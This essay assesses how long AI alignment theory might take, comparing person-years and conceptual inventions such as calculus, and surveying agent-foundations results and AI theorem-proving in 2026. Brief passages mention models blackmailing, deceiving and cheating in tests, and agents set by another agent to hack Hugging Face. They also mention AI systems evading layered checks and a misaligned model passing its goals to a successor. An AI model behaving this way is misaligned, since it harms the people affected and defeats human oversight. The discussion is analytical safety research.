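P versus NP is further along Olah's scale than Apollo, yet mathematicians have done less than a 500th as much work on it. They have ruled out three approaches, and according to the post some hope they have now found one that could work. The author guesses the whole problem might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about as many as steam-engine safety. So beyond Apollo, the scale no longer measures effort. The author thinks it measures how much a problem depends on a new kind of idea, which a government can't get by hiring more people. Conceptual inventions belong at that end of the scale.

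To place alignment on the scale, the author asked how far the other fields had got after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had safety valves, regular inspections and most of thermodynamics. It reached 27,000 around 1900, when the job was nearly finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 in 1945, with the V-2, and 27,000 in about 1954, when most informed people thought a manned Moon landing was decades away. Alignment seemed to the author less advanced than steam-engine safety had been after the same amount of work, but more advanced than rocketry had been, so probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo.

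The author's "gut" feeling is that alignment is about 10 percent done, or perhaps 20 percent excluding the routine work. With 10,000 person-years so far, the middle of the range, that implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. The field grows by about 20 percent a year, so in five years its total work will be two and a half times what it is now, and alignment would be 25 to 50 percent done. If the field grew by 50 percent a year instead, alignment would be 40 to 80 percent done by then. These forecasts assume that progress is proportional to person-years.

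### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the arithmetic behind the steam-engine figure is wrong. Its largest component is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, supposedly from 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, but that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The estimate may be based on far fewer inspectors in the early years, but the post doesn't mention this. The lower ends of the four components also add up to 12,600, not 15,000. These errors don't change the order of the scale, because Apollo took more than 100 times as much work as steam-engine safety on the published figures, and still about 40 times as much if the inspection figure is corrected upwards.

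The Apollo estimate is more believable. Nearly all of it is NASA's work from 1958 to 1972, with an average of just over 200,000 people, which is consistent with the usual figure of 400,000 for the programme's peak.

For alignment, the author collected six estimates from Claude and ChatGPT. The lowest was 3,500–7,900 person-years and the highest was 12,000–26,000. The author then added some related work on how neural networks learn, and used the lowest minimum and the highest maximum. ChatGPT's two most thorough estimates were so much higher than Claude's that the author considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving bad answers on a question about AI safety. Most of the difference came from how much each model adjusted McAleese's figures for the people he had missed.

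McAleese listed organisations and guessed how many people at each work on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and published research. If every organisation had its 2025 staff from the start, his lists add up to about 3,500 person-years of technical work and 2,900 of policy and advocacy work. That assumption exaggerates the early years, as McAleese conceded when someone who was around in 2015 told him his figure for that year was too high. If each organisation instead grew steadily from one person, the total is a little over half as large.

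On the other hand, McAleese left people out. An academic commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that it counts the staff of AI safety organisations, while many people do such research elsewhere, for example in universities. Another reader noticed that his figures for past years keep rising as he discovers more people, and inferred that he is probably still missing a third to a half of the field. Doubling his total to allow for a missing half gives about 13,000 person-years. A range of 3,500 to 13,000 therefore fits the evidence better than one that goes up to 27,000.

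Only a small part of this work is on alignment theory. Of the roughly 600 technical researchers on McAleese's list, 13 are at organisations he classes under theory, provably safe AI or agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals). Those organisations and MIRI's former research team account for 180 to 310 person-years since 2000. People elsewhere also work on theory, so the true figure is higher, but it is probably closer to the 130 person-years for calculus than to the thousands for AI safety as a whole. Thermodynamics is likewise a small part of the estimate for steam-engine safety, at 500 to 1,200 person-years, or about 4 percent of the total. Measured in research effort, the search for alignment theory has hardly been slow.

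Whether the other 96 percent of the work matters more is a separate dispute that depends on whether alignment needs a new theory at all. According to the full title of the forum post *PSA*, almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, meaning the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Someone who shares the worry replied that it would still be a "huge mistake" to conclude that the incremental work most people do doesn't help.

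### Learning from explosions

Person-years also don't measure the harm done while people were learning. Most of the work on steam-engine safety came after 1855. By then people had been using steam engines for well over a century, and boilers often exploded and killed people nearby. Engineers could study the wreckage and build a better boiler.

Hubinger wrote that if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, it falls in the trivial or steam-engine part of the scale, and he expects the field to manage that. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees with that expectation. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. The post asks readers to imagine having to build such a vehicle in 1765, knowing only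 about steam pumps, and dying if they get it wrong. Similarly, methods that align one AI system might fail on a more capable successor because of problems that a little tinkering would fix, but the successor might not give its developers the chance. A company might also skip work it knows how to do for fear of losing a race.

Some readers replied that this misreads the scale, because if people have to succeed at the first attempt, the problem is harder than the steam engine and Olah's diagram should already place it further along. Others thought AI development is more gradual than the jump from a pump to a vehicle, since developers first train many smaller systems of the same design. The first reply is fair as a point about definitions, but it means a person-year total doesn't determine a problem's position on the scale. Fifty thousand person-years of work before anyone builds a dangerous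 system is much harder to arrange than the same amount spread over a century of accidents.

### Do more people make research faster?

Economists often write the rate of technological progress as a formula. In the version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the growth rate of technology A with S researchers is

αS^λ A^(−β)

where α is a constant, β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, a field with 100 times as many people moves 100 times as fast. If λ is 1/2, it moves 10 times as fast, and if λ is 0, it moves no faster at all. The speed-up factor for a growing field therefore depends on λ as much as on its size.

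Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that even this formula overstates how much adding researchers can speed up progress. The formula implies that, as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can look for the next one. Two teams that design the same improvement also achieve no more than one team would. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing up and recombining work raise the ceiling, but inventing those tools also takes research.

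Nate Soares of MIRI thinks adding researchers can't speed up alignment much more than it already has. In his experience, researchers with the vision to lead don't "stack", because each new one sets off in a new direction instead of speeding up the others. For instance, he sees no synergy between the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky and that of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher. Assistants might make one such person twice as fast, but Soares has tried and failed several times to get leading researchers to work in the same direction. In what he calls a crappy toy model, each vision takes 30 years of study to succeed, so a field with 100 visions takes as long as a field with one.

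The conclusion depends on every path taking the same fixed time. One reader pointed out that if each path takes 30 years on average but could succeed at any time, ten people on ten separate paths would wait only three years on average for the first success. The truth could easily be in between. If each path takes 15 years that nobody can skip, plus a random wait that averages another 15, ten people reduce the average wait from 30 years to 16.5, and a thousand reduce it to barely more than 15. Other readers thought culture was part of the reason alignment researchers don't build on each other's work. University researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, while the online forums where much of alignment theory appears reward people for starting afresh.

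In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares divides alignment research into work that many people can do at once, such as observing how existing models behave, and work that has to happen in sequence, such as finding the right concepts. In his example, the sequential work takes 25 years and very capable AI is 26 years away. Any project that brings such AI two years closer is fatal, because the AI arrives a year before the sequential work is finished, even if the project also completes 900 person-years of the parallel work. On this view, most of the field's growth since 2020 has little effect on when alignment theory arrives.

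### Waiting for a new generation

A commenter on Soares's argument argued that new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature. In the commenter's view, the founders' ideas are so striking that their first students mostly fill in details, and only people who grow up with the ideas learn to criticise them, which takes 20 to 30 years. The commenter thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old and had another 25 to 35 to go, although subtracting its age from 30 to 40 years leaves 15 to 30. Soares thinks that fields often advance when young people learn a flawed set of concepts well enough to replace it. If alignment has to go through that three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

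The history of calculus fits this quite well. Newton learned coordinate geometry as a student, and he had a general method for calculus 29 years after Descartes published his geometry. For the eleven inventions compared earlier, the median time from the start of sustained work was 8 years to a working core and 32 years to a rigorous foundation, so fields often become useful long before they mature.

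A new generation can also arrive in less than 30 years. Turing was 23 when he answered Hilbert and Ackermann's question in 1936, about the same age as Newton in 1666. He had heard about Gödel's 1931 theorem in a lecture course at Cambridge the year before. Nash was 21 when he published his extension of game theory, six years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. These newcomers were young, as the commenter would expect, but they didn't have to wait for their teachers to grow old. They needed someone to teach them the latest work, and a field can speed that up by writing textbooks and running courses.

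Yudkowsky suggested that science is slow because nobody expects scientists to be fast. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science*, set in a future society, a teacher asks his students why the physicists of our time were confused about quantum mechanics for over thirty years. The teacher's answer is that they "thought it was acceptable to take thirty years to solve a problem". He argues that thirty days contain 28,800 waking minutes, which is time for 5,760 insights at five minutes each, and that surely no single problem needs so many. One student adds that the physicists, unlike the people who built the atomic bomb, had no practical use for an answer.

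The teacher admits that nobody keeps up such a pace, and he assumes that the necessary evidence is already available. But parts of the argument hold outside fiction. Shannon worked on information theory in his spare time, and a deadline might have brought it forward by several years. The Covid vaccines of 2020 were ready within a year because governments and companies were in a hurry. But both the vaccines and the bomb relied on science that other people had worked out earlier, and there are few cases in which urgency produced the underlying concepts. P versus NP has had a million-dollar prize since 2000 and is still unsolved. Alignment researchers have believed for 25 years that their problem is urgent, so it is hard to blame their lack of a theory on complacency.

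### How to tell which it is

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some point extra agents will mostly repeat each other's work. The experimenters could then improve the agents' tools for coordination and see how far that point moves. Because every group starts from the same place, the experiment would separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of a field, which historical data mix together.

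The experiment requires scoring progress towards alignment theory, which nobody knows how to do. It might still work on the parts that have nearly been formulated as problems, such as the off-switch problem. If sixteen researchers or agents solved such problems no faster than four, Soares would have a good case. If they were much faster, the difficulty would have to be in deciding which problems to pose.

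One could also check whether the existing research programmes use each other's results. If Soares is right that leading researchers don't build on one another's work, results proved in one programme should rarely be used in another's proofs. Counting citations wouldn't be enough, since people cite work they don't use, but someone could read the main papers and record which earlier results each proof depends on. A long chain of results, each needing the one before, would suggest that time is the constraint. Many short, separate chains would mean that the programmes could run in parallel and that more of them are worth funding.

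## Is alignment theory the kind of problem that calculus was?

Yudkowsky thinks alignment theory is the kind of problem that calculus was. In 2018 MIRI published his dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, set in a world that has aeroplanes but not Newton's work. People there expect to reach the Moon by pointing a vehicle at it and correcting the vehicle's course whenever it drifts. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, objects that nobody can plot a path from the Earth to the Moon, even for a simplified rocket. She thinks people have more basic problems to work on than steering fins, because they can't yet explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun.

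Beth's colleagues study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, supposing that the Earth is a perfect sphere without air. The real Newton solved this problem. A ball falls about 5 metres in its first second, however fast it is moving sideways, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 5 metres over 8 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 8 kilometres a second therefore falls only as fast as the ground curves away, so it never lands. Alfonso, the sceptic in the dialogue, keeps pointing out that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. Her institute is also stuck on how to add up large numbers of tiny changes, because it doesn't have calculus.

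On a Future of Life Institute page, MIRI placed our understanding of alignment at the "what is calculus?" stage. On this view, researchers still lack the concepts to describe a working design, let alone prove that it works.

The dialogue explains this view but gives no evidence for it, as one of its defenders acknowledged online. The real history doesn't settle the matter either, because Newton published his theory of gravity 270 years before the first satellite, and nobody has ever had to do rocketry without it. One reader thought engineers would have managed by fitting a curve to the results of earlier launches, which would have given them a good enough rule for aiming. But that takes many launches that miss, so whether it would work depends on how many failures people can tolerate.

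Reaching the Moon also took more than theory. *an extended rocket alignment analogy* describes the search for fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket but stable enough not to blow it up, and for materials that could survive the heat. (Some of its examples come from the Space Shuttle, but the Apollo engineers had similar problems.) Someone in 1800 who wanted to go to the Moon might have guessed that chemistry and orbital mechanics would help, but could not have said which chemists were doing the relevant work. In 1400 nearly everything was missing, including any systematic way of doing science. The post recommends both theory and engineering for alignment, since it is hard to tell while working on the problem which one the solution will depend on.

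### A world that contains the reasoner

The usual theories of rational choice treat an agent like a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons, and could in principle hold every possible version of the game in mind. A robot in the real world is part of that world and much smaller than it, and the facts it has to reason about include its own decision. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that nobody knows how to define good reasoning for such a robot, even in theory.

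Suppose a robot can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. A standard way to choose is to compare the money it expects given each action. But if the robot understands its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero, and its expected money given that it takes the $5 is zero divided by zero. Before calculus, trying to calculate speed at an instant also gave zero divided by zero.

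The remedy from calculus doesn't carry over easily. One could make the robot take the wrong note with a small probability and shrink that probability towards zero. But the robot would then learn what happens when it takes a note by accident, which can differ from what happens when it chooses to. For example, if an exact copy of the robot faces the same choice, both will make the same decision, but an accident happens to only one of them.

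A robot that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking the $5 gives x, and taking the $10 gives y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One such statement, P, is "if the robot takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the robot finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the robot doesn't take the $10, and logicians count an if-statement as true whenever its condition is false. The robot's own logic is strong enough to prove that if P has a proof, P is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that any system that can prove this can also prove P. Given enough time, the robot therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

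Nobody builds robots like this, and existing machines have no trouble choosing the larger note. The example has the same role in alignment as the cannonball has in rocketry. It shows that the standard definition of a good decision fails for a machine that understands itself, and very capable AI systems may understand themselves well. A related difficulty arises when a system builds a more intelligent successor, because it has to trust reasoning it can't follow in detail.

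Some researchers doubt that the confusion is so deep. Cole Wyeth, who works on these problems, suggests in *We are confused about agency* that the title phrase has become a sign of membership in the research culture around MIRI, and he isn't sure it is true.

### Prices for unproved statements

The best-known piece of progress is logical induction, which applies to someone who is unsure about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory can't describe such a person, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

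*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the market priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A trader who sold one share in each statement would keep the 50 cents nine times out of ten and lose 50 cents the other time, after paying out $1. The average profit would be 40 cents a share, so total profits would grow without limit. Roughly, a market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. So if the later digits are hard to predict, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

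Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion. They also proved that the criterion implies many other desirable properties, such as well-calibrated probabilities and accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs. Earlier researchers had mostly listed such properties, because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. The criterion is a single definition that implies most of the list, which is what one would hope for from a conceptual invention.

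Its inventors call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, has poor guarantees about how soon its beliefs become good, and doesn't make decisions. One researcher in the same area called it a work of genius that does very little for alignment, but expected most colleagues to disagree.

Other work since then has tried to model the reasoner as part of the world. Much of it starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain AIXI itself. In 2015 MIRI researchers addressed this problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves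 consult the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. In 2016 Jan Leike and two colleagues showed that a computer can approximate one of these oracles as closely as one likes, given unlimited time.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a simpler idea, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. In an environment that only repeats each action back, the agent may never become reliably confident of this trivial rule if an adversary chooses the actions. A standard correction to the probabilities removes the problem for every environment without randomness. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version with reflective oracles, but that version assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear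 how the agent would handle a chance to improve itself.

Agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also predict their own behaviour together with the world's, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites both the 2015 work and logical induction. So in at least one line of theory, people have built on earlier results for eleven years, which one would not expect from Soares's remarks about researchers who each set off in a new direction.

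In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a theorem closer to what engineers would want. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered agents that, unlike the thermostat, keep doing well under a wide range of such changes. They proved that, in almost all cases, someone who knows the agent's goal can use its choices to work out a model of what causes what in its environment. But in alignment people are unsure about the goal, and someone who doesn't know it can't generally recover both the goal and the model, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

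### A hundred years, or three hundred

Few people who think a theory is necessary have said how long it would take. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one of the clearest answers in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It says that humanity "probably wouldn't have much trouble" if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong theory if it had three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter. Its example is astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth until Galileo saw moons going round Jupiter.

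Galileo is a slightly odd example, because he only had to look through a telescope. Astronomers corrected their theory without sending anything into space or surviving a disaster. Mathematicians often agree without any observations, because they can check each other's proofs. The pessimistic answer therefore assumes that the decisive evidence about alignment can only come from a dangerous system. If researchers found the right definitions, they could do much of the checking on paper, though a proof about the wrong definition wouldn't show that a system is safe.

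In an online discussion, several researchers considered whether alignment was on track to be solved within a hundred years. One thought the previous ten years had produced far less than a tenth of the necessary work, and guessed that there was a 25 percent chance of success within a century. If the chance of solving the problem stays the same each year until it is solved, that guess implies a half-life of about 240 years, twice as long as for famous mathematical conjectures.

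Another participant said they would have felt very good about the same ten years if there were no deadline. They cited natural latents, which are conditions under which the internal concepts of two different minds must be translatable into each other, and progress in understanding how neural networks learn. They added that the field has probably spent less in twenty years than CERN, the particle physics laboratory, spends in one year, which is about €1.2 billion.

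A third person thought humanity hadn't yet made even a half-serious attempt at the problem, and that deep problems usually need large groups of researchers, a few people of the highest ability, or both. The same person admitted the problem could be unsolvable. Even if the whole world had worked on Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's plan to derive mathematics from logic, it might only have reached Gödel's theorem sooner.

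These are all guesses by people close to the work, and they disagree about what the same ten years of results show. Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of a change of strategy. MIRI had turned to policy and public communication because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement concerns the time available, so it doesn't show that the theory is impossible.

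### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, has written that moving from one paradigm to the next takes decades at best and centuries at worst. He gave this as a reason not to rely entirely on a new theory of agency. The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where it means, roughly, a successful piece of science that shows everyone in a field what to work on and how. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue about the basics. *My research agenda in agent foundations* mentions that people often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", and describes a field in which researchers don't yet understand even the basic objects of study.

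One objection is that the theory of agency already has a paradigm, in which a rational agent maximises expected utility. The robot with the two notes would then be an anomaly in a working theory, like the small errors in predictions of Mercury's orbit before general relativity. Another critic thinks alignment researchers have misread Kuhn. The researchers explain their frameworks to one another at length, but in Kuhn's account an approach wins by solving problems that people in the other schools already consider important.

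More seriously, Kuhn's stages have little empirical support as a method of prediction. He drew them from a limited number of episodes, mostly in physics, astronomy and chemistry, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses in which he used the word "paradigm". The eleven inventions compared earlier don't follow one pattern. Einstein replaced a theory of gravity that had worked extremely well for two centuries, while information theory arrived without a long contest between rival schools. General relativity and computability each went from a stated problem to a working core in eight years, so we can't assume that such inventions take decades. Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic fairly describes how much its researchers disagree, but it doesn't help forecast how long a theory will take.

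### Safety without a theory

In most fields, safety has come from many layers of engineering, as it did for steam boilers. One researcher argued online that alignment is by nature an engineering task, and that it is a mistake to ask which part of a proposal solves the hard problem. In his view, spaceflight and the progress from vacuum tubes to modern chips only required improving and combining many components, without a special insight. But rocket engineers had Newton's mechanics and chip designers had quantum physics, so these examples show what engineering can do once the concepts exist.

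The protection that several layers of checks give depends on whether they fail independently. If four checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if the AI system recognises and evades all four checks one time in a hundred, about one in 100 gets through, and adding a fifth check of the same kind hardly helps.

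The stronger argument is that alignment has turned out easier than people feared. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. They expected powerful systems to learn by trial and error in simulations, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Language models instead learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, and they pick up a good understanding of what people value from it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

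Garriga-Alonso's main argument is that people can fail many times and recover. When a bridge falls, engineers use what they learn to build the next one. Each new AI model is only slightly better than the last, so no single model suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over, and each well-aligned model can help people supervise its successor. If this works, people only need a method that works for the next model, not a theory that covers all future systems.

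Alignment has to keep working from one generation of models to the next, though. If each generation has a 98 percent chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance that twenty in a row do so is 67 percent. Hubinger worries that a secretly misaligned model could help design its successor. If it could pass on its own goals, it wouldn't need to take over the world itself. He also says his team at Anthropic still relies heavily on people reading what models do.

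Several people Transformer interviewed or quoted agree that the hardest part is still to come. Leike, who worked on reflective oracles and now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said early in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. That stage was ending in mathematics by the summer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says methods for supervising smarter systems have worked better than he expected, but he thinks much of this will stop working once models are far more capable than people. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer, which he doesn't expect without regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

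None of these four says the missing part is a new branch of mathematics. Someone can think alignment is unsolved and still expect experiments to solve it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. Investigators worked out what happened by reading the agents' written reasoning. The incident supports Garriga-Alonso in one way, because people survived it and could study it. But it also supports Hubinger, because newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. By May 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours, so there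 is also more to check.

### Feature by feature

The next table compares alignment theory with calculus, and also with provable security in cryptography, which is closer to it in some ways.

| Feature | Calculus, 1635–1684 | Provable security, 1976–1982 | Alignment theory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers to check against | Areas the Greeks had proved, and sums anyone could do | Broken ciphers, which show only what fails | Present models, but none far beyond people |
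| Precise target | The tangent or area of any given curve | None until 1982 | None agreed |
| Prerequisites in place | Yes, from 1637 | Yes | Unknown |
| Tolerance of error | High | Limited, since leaked secrets stay leaked | Disputed, possibly none |
| Deadline | None | None | Yes, at an unknown date |
| Unrigorous method enough | Yes, for over a century | Risky | Disputed |

Seventeenth-century mathematicians could reliably check new methods against proven results. Fermat's rectangles give an area of 2/3 under y = x² between −1 and 1. The rectangle around that part of the curve has an area of 2, which leaves 4/3 for the parabolic segment, as Archimedes had proved. Shimi's *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* compares alignment to curing a disease that doesn't exist yet, with no patients to study and no way to try out a drug. That comparison fit better before there were capable language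 models. Researchers can now study models that may have a mild form of the problem, but they disagree about whether the same solutions will work on the severe form.

Alignment theory also differs from calculus because an AI system, unlike a curve, might behave differently when someone measures it. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to pass the tests. Cryptographers face a similar difficulty, because an attacker who has found a hole in a cipher has a reason to keep quiet about it. They made progress once Goldwasser and Micali had defined security exactly, but alignment theory has no such definition yet. Levine sets out two mathematical accounts of what a goal and a belief are, one from economics and one from neuroscience, and treats neither as final. But he thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure some useful properties of AI systems, such as how well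 people can understand their internal concepts.

The prerequisites are the hardest feature to judge. In *Agent foundations*, a researcher doubts that Archimedes could have found any of the basic results of computability theory, although these don't depend on experiments. Alignment researchers have computability, probability and game theory, but they can't tell whether something else is missing. One faintly encouraging sign is that two lines of work, natural latents and a newer theory called condensation, take different approaches to when different minds share the same concepts. But these researchers read each other's work, so this is weaker evidence that the prerequisites are in place than Newton and Leibniz's independent work on calculus was.

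Mathematicians would have lost little if calculus had taken another fifty years, but an alignment theory could arrive too late to be of any use. Having a deadline doesn't by itself change how long a theory takes.

People used calculus for well over a century before anyone justified it. Whether alignment theory could also be used without a rigorous foundation depends on the standard it has to meet. In the rocket dialogue, Beth says that a design might work in reality only if someone can rigorously show that it works in principle. She asks for a simplified design that is definite enough for other people to find its mistakes, not for a complete proof. Leibniz's calculus would have met this standard, since its rules gave definite answers even though he couldn't say what dx was. The relevant figure from calculus would then be the 49 years to a working core, not the further 137 years until Cauchy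 justified it. If an AI system may be looking for gaps in the method, the standard has to be higher. In provable security, the working core and the rigorous foundation both date from 1982, because the method was only worth having with the proof.

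## Does AI that proves theorems make the historical durations obsolete?

AI that proves theorems largely makes the historical durations obsolete for problems that have already been posed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks the open problems of mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. The old rate was below 1 percent of the list a year, which is consistent with the 100-year half-life of older conjectures. At the new rate, half of the remaining problems would be resolved in eleven months, though the rate will probably fall if the easier ones were resolved first.

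Like the older lists of conjectures, this count leaves out conceptual inventions. Whether the durations of those inventions are also obsolete depends on whether AI can invent concepts as well as prove theorems.

### What AI proved in the autumn of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published solutions by an unreleased model to hundreds of open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 percent, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each took one prompt to one AI agent. On average, each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

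*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. The paper puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result, which is at most a month or two of a mathematician's salary.

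The most important result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It amounts to the claim that the number of primes below x differs from a known estimate by no more than roughly the square root of x. The October proof established a weaker limit, x^(7/8). For the roughly 280 trillion primes below 10^16, the weaker limit allows an error of about 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis allows only about 100 million. Still, nobody had proved a limit with any power of x below 1. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). This proof didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

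Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians normally need months to check a proof of this importance, but *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean announced on 21 November that this one had passed.

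Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. A table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. The two formulas differ only in their signs for larger tables too. A computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in about n³ steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. VP ≠ VNP is Leslie Valiant's conjecture, from the late 1970s, that no method built from additions and multiplications can always compute the permanent in fewer steps than some fixed power of n.

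Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals e^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The result does not cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent is as easy to compute as the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that people in his field had long considered this conjecture a warm-up for P versus NP, which is still open.

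### Problems that seemed to need a new theory

Mathematicians had expected even the weaker result about primes to require new concepts, but it did not. Experts who have worked through the proof told Quanta Magazine that it finds hidden connections between old ideas. Alexander Dunn, who pioneered some of the techniques it uses with Radziwiłł, called it a synthesis of well-known ideas. The proof does contain a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers are left after striking out the multiples of others. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

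Something similar happened with VP ≠ VNP. Since about 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and others had been developing a theory from algebra and geometry to attack a closely related question. Neither company's proof uses it. As far as Aaronson could tell a day later, both proofs compress the computation in some ingenious way and then use diagonalisation. Diagonalisation is Georg Cantor's method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list, by making it differ from the first item in the first place, from the second in the second, and so on.

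These experts knew their problems very well but were still wrong about what a solution would take. People who say that alignment needs something like calculus are making the same kind of judgement with much less evidence. Perhaps the concepts it needs already exist in probability, logic and game theory, and nobody has put them together properly.

There is a selection effect here, though, because an AI that is good at combining known ideas will solve the problems for which known ideas suffice, whatever people had said about them beforehand. Any problem that needs a new theory is likely to be among the 3,600 or so that OpenAI's model failed to solve. It is also too early to say whether the Riemann hypothesis needed a new theory, since nobody has read the proof.

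### More than counterexamples

In August 2026, just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers tried to work out which problems LLMs were good at. He noticed that they could prove hard statements, but that nearly all of their most famous results were counterexamples (Gowers 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*).

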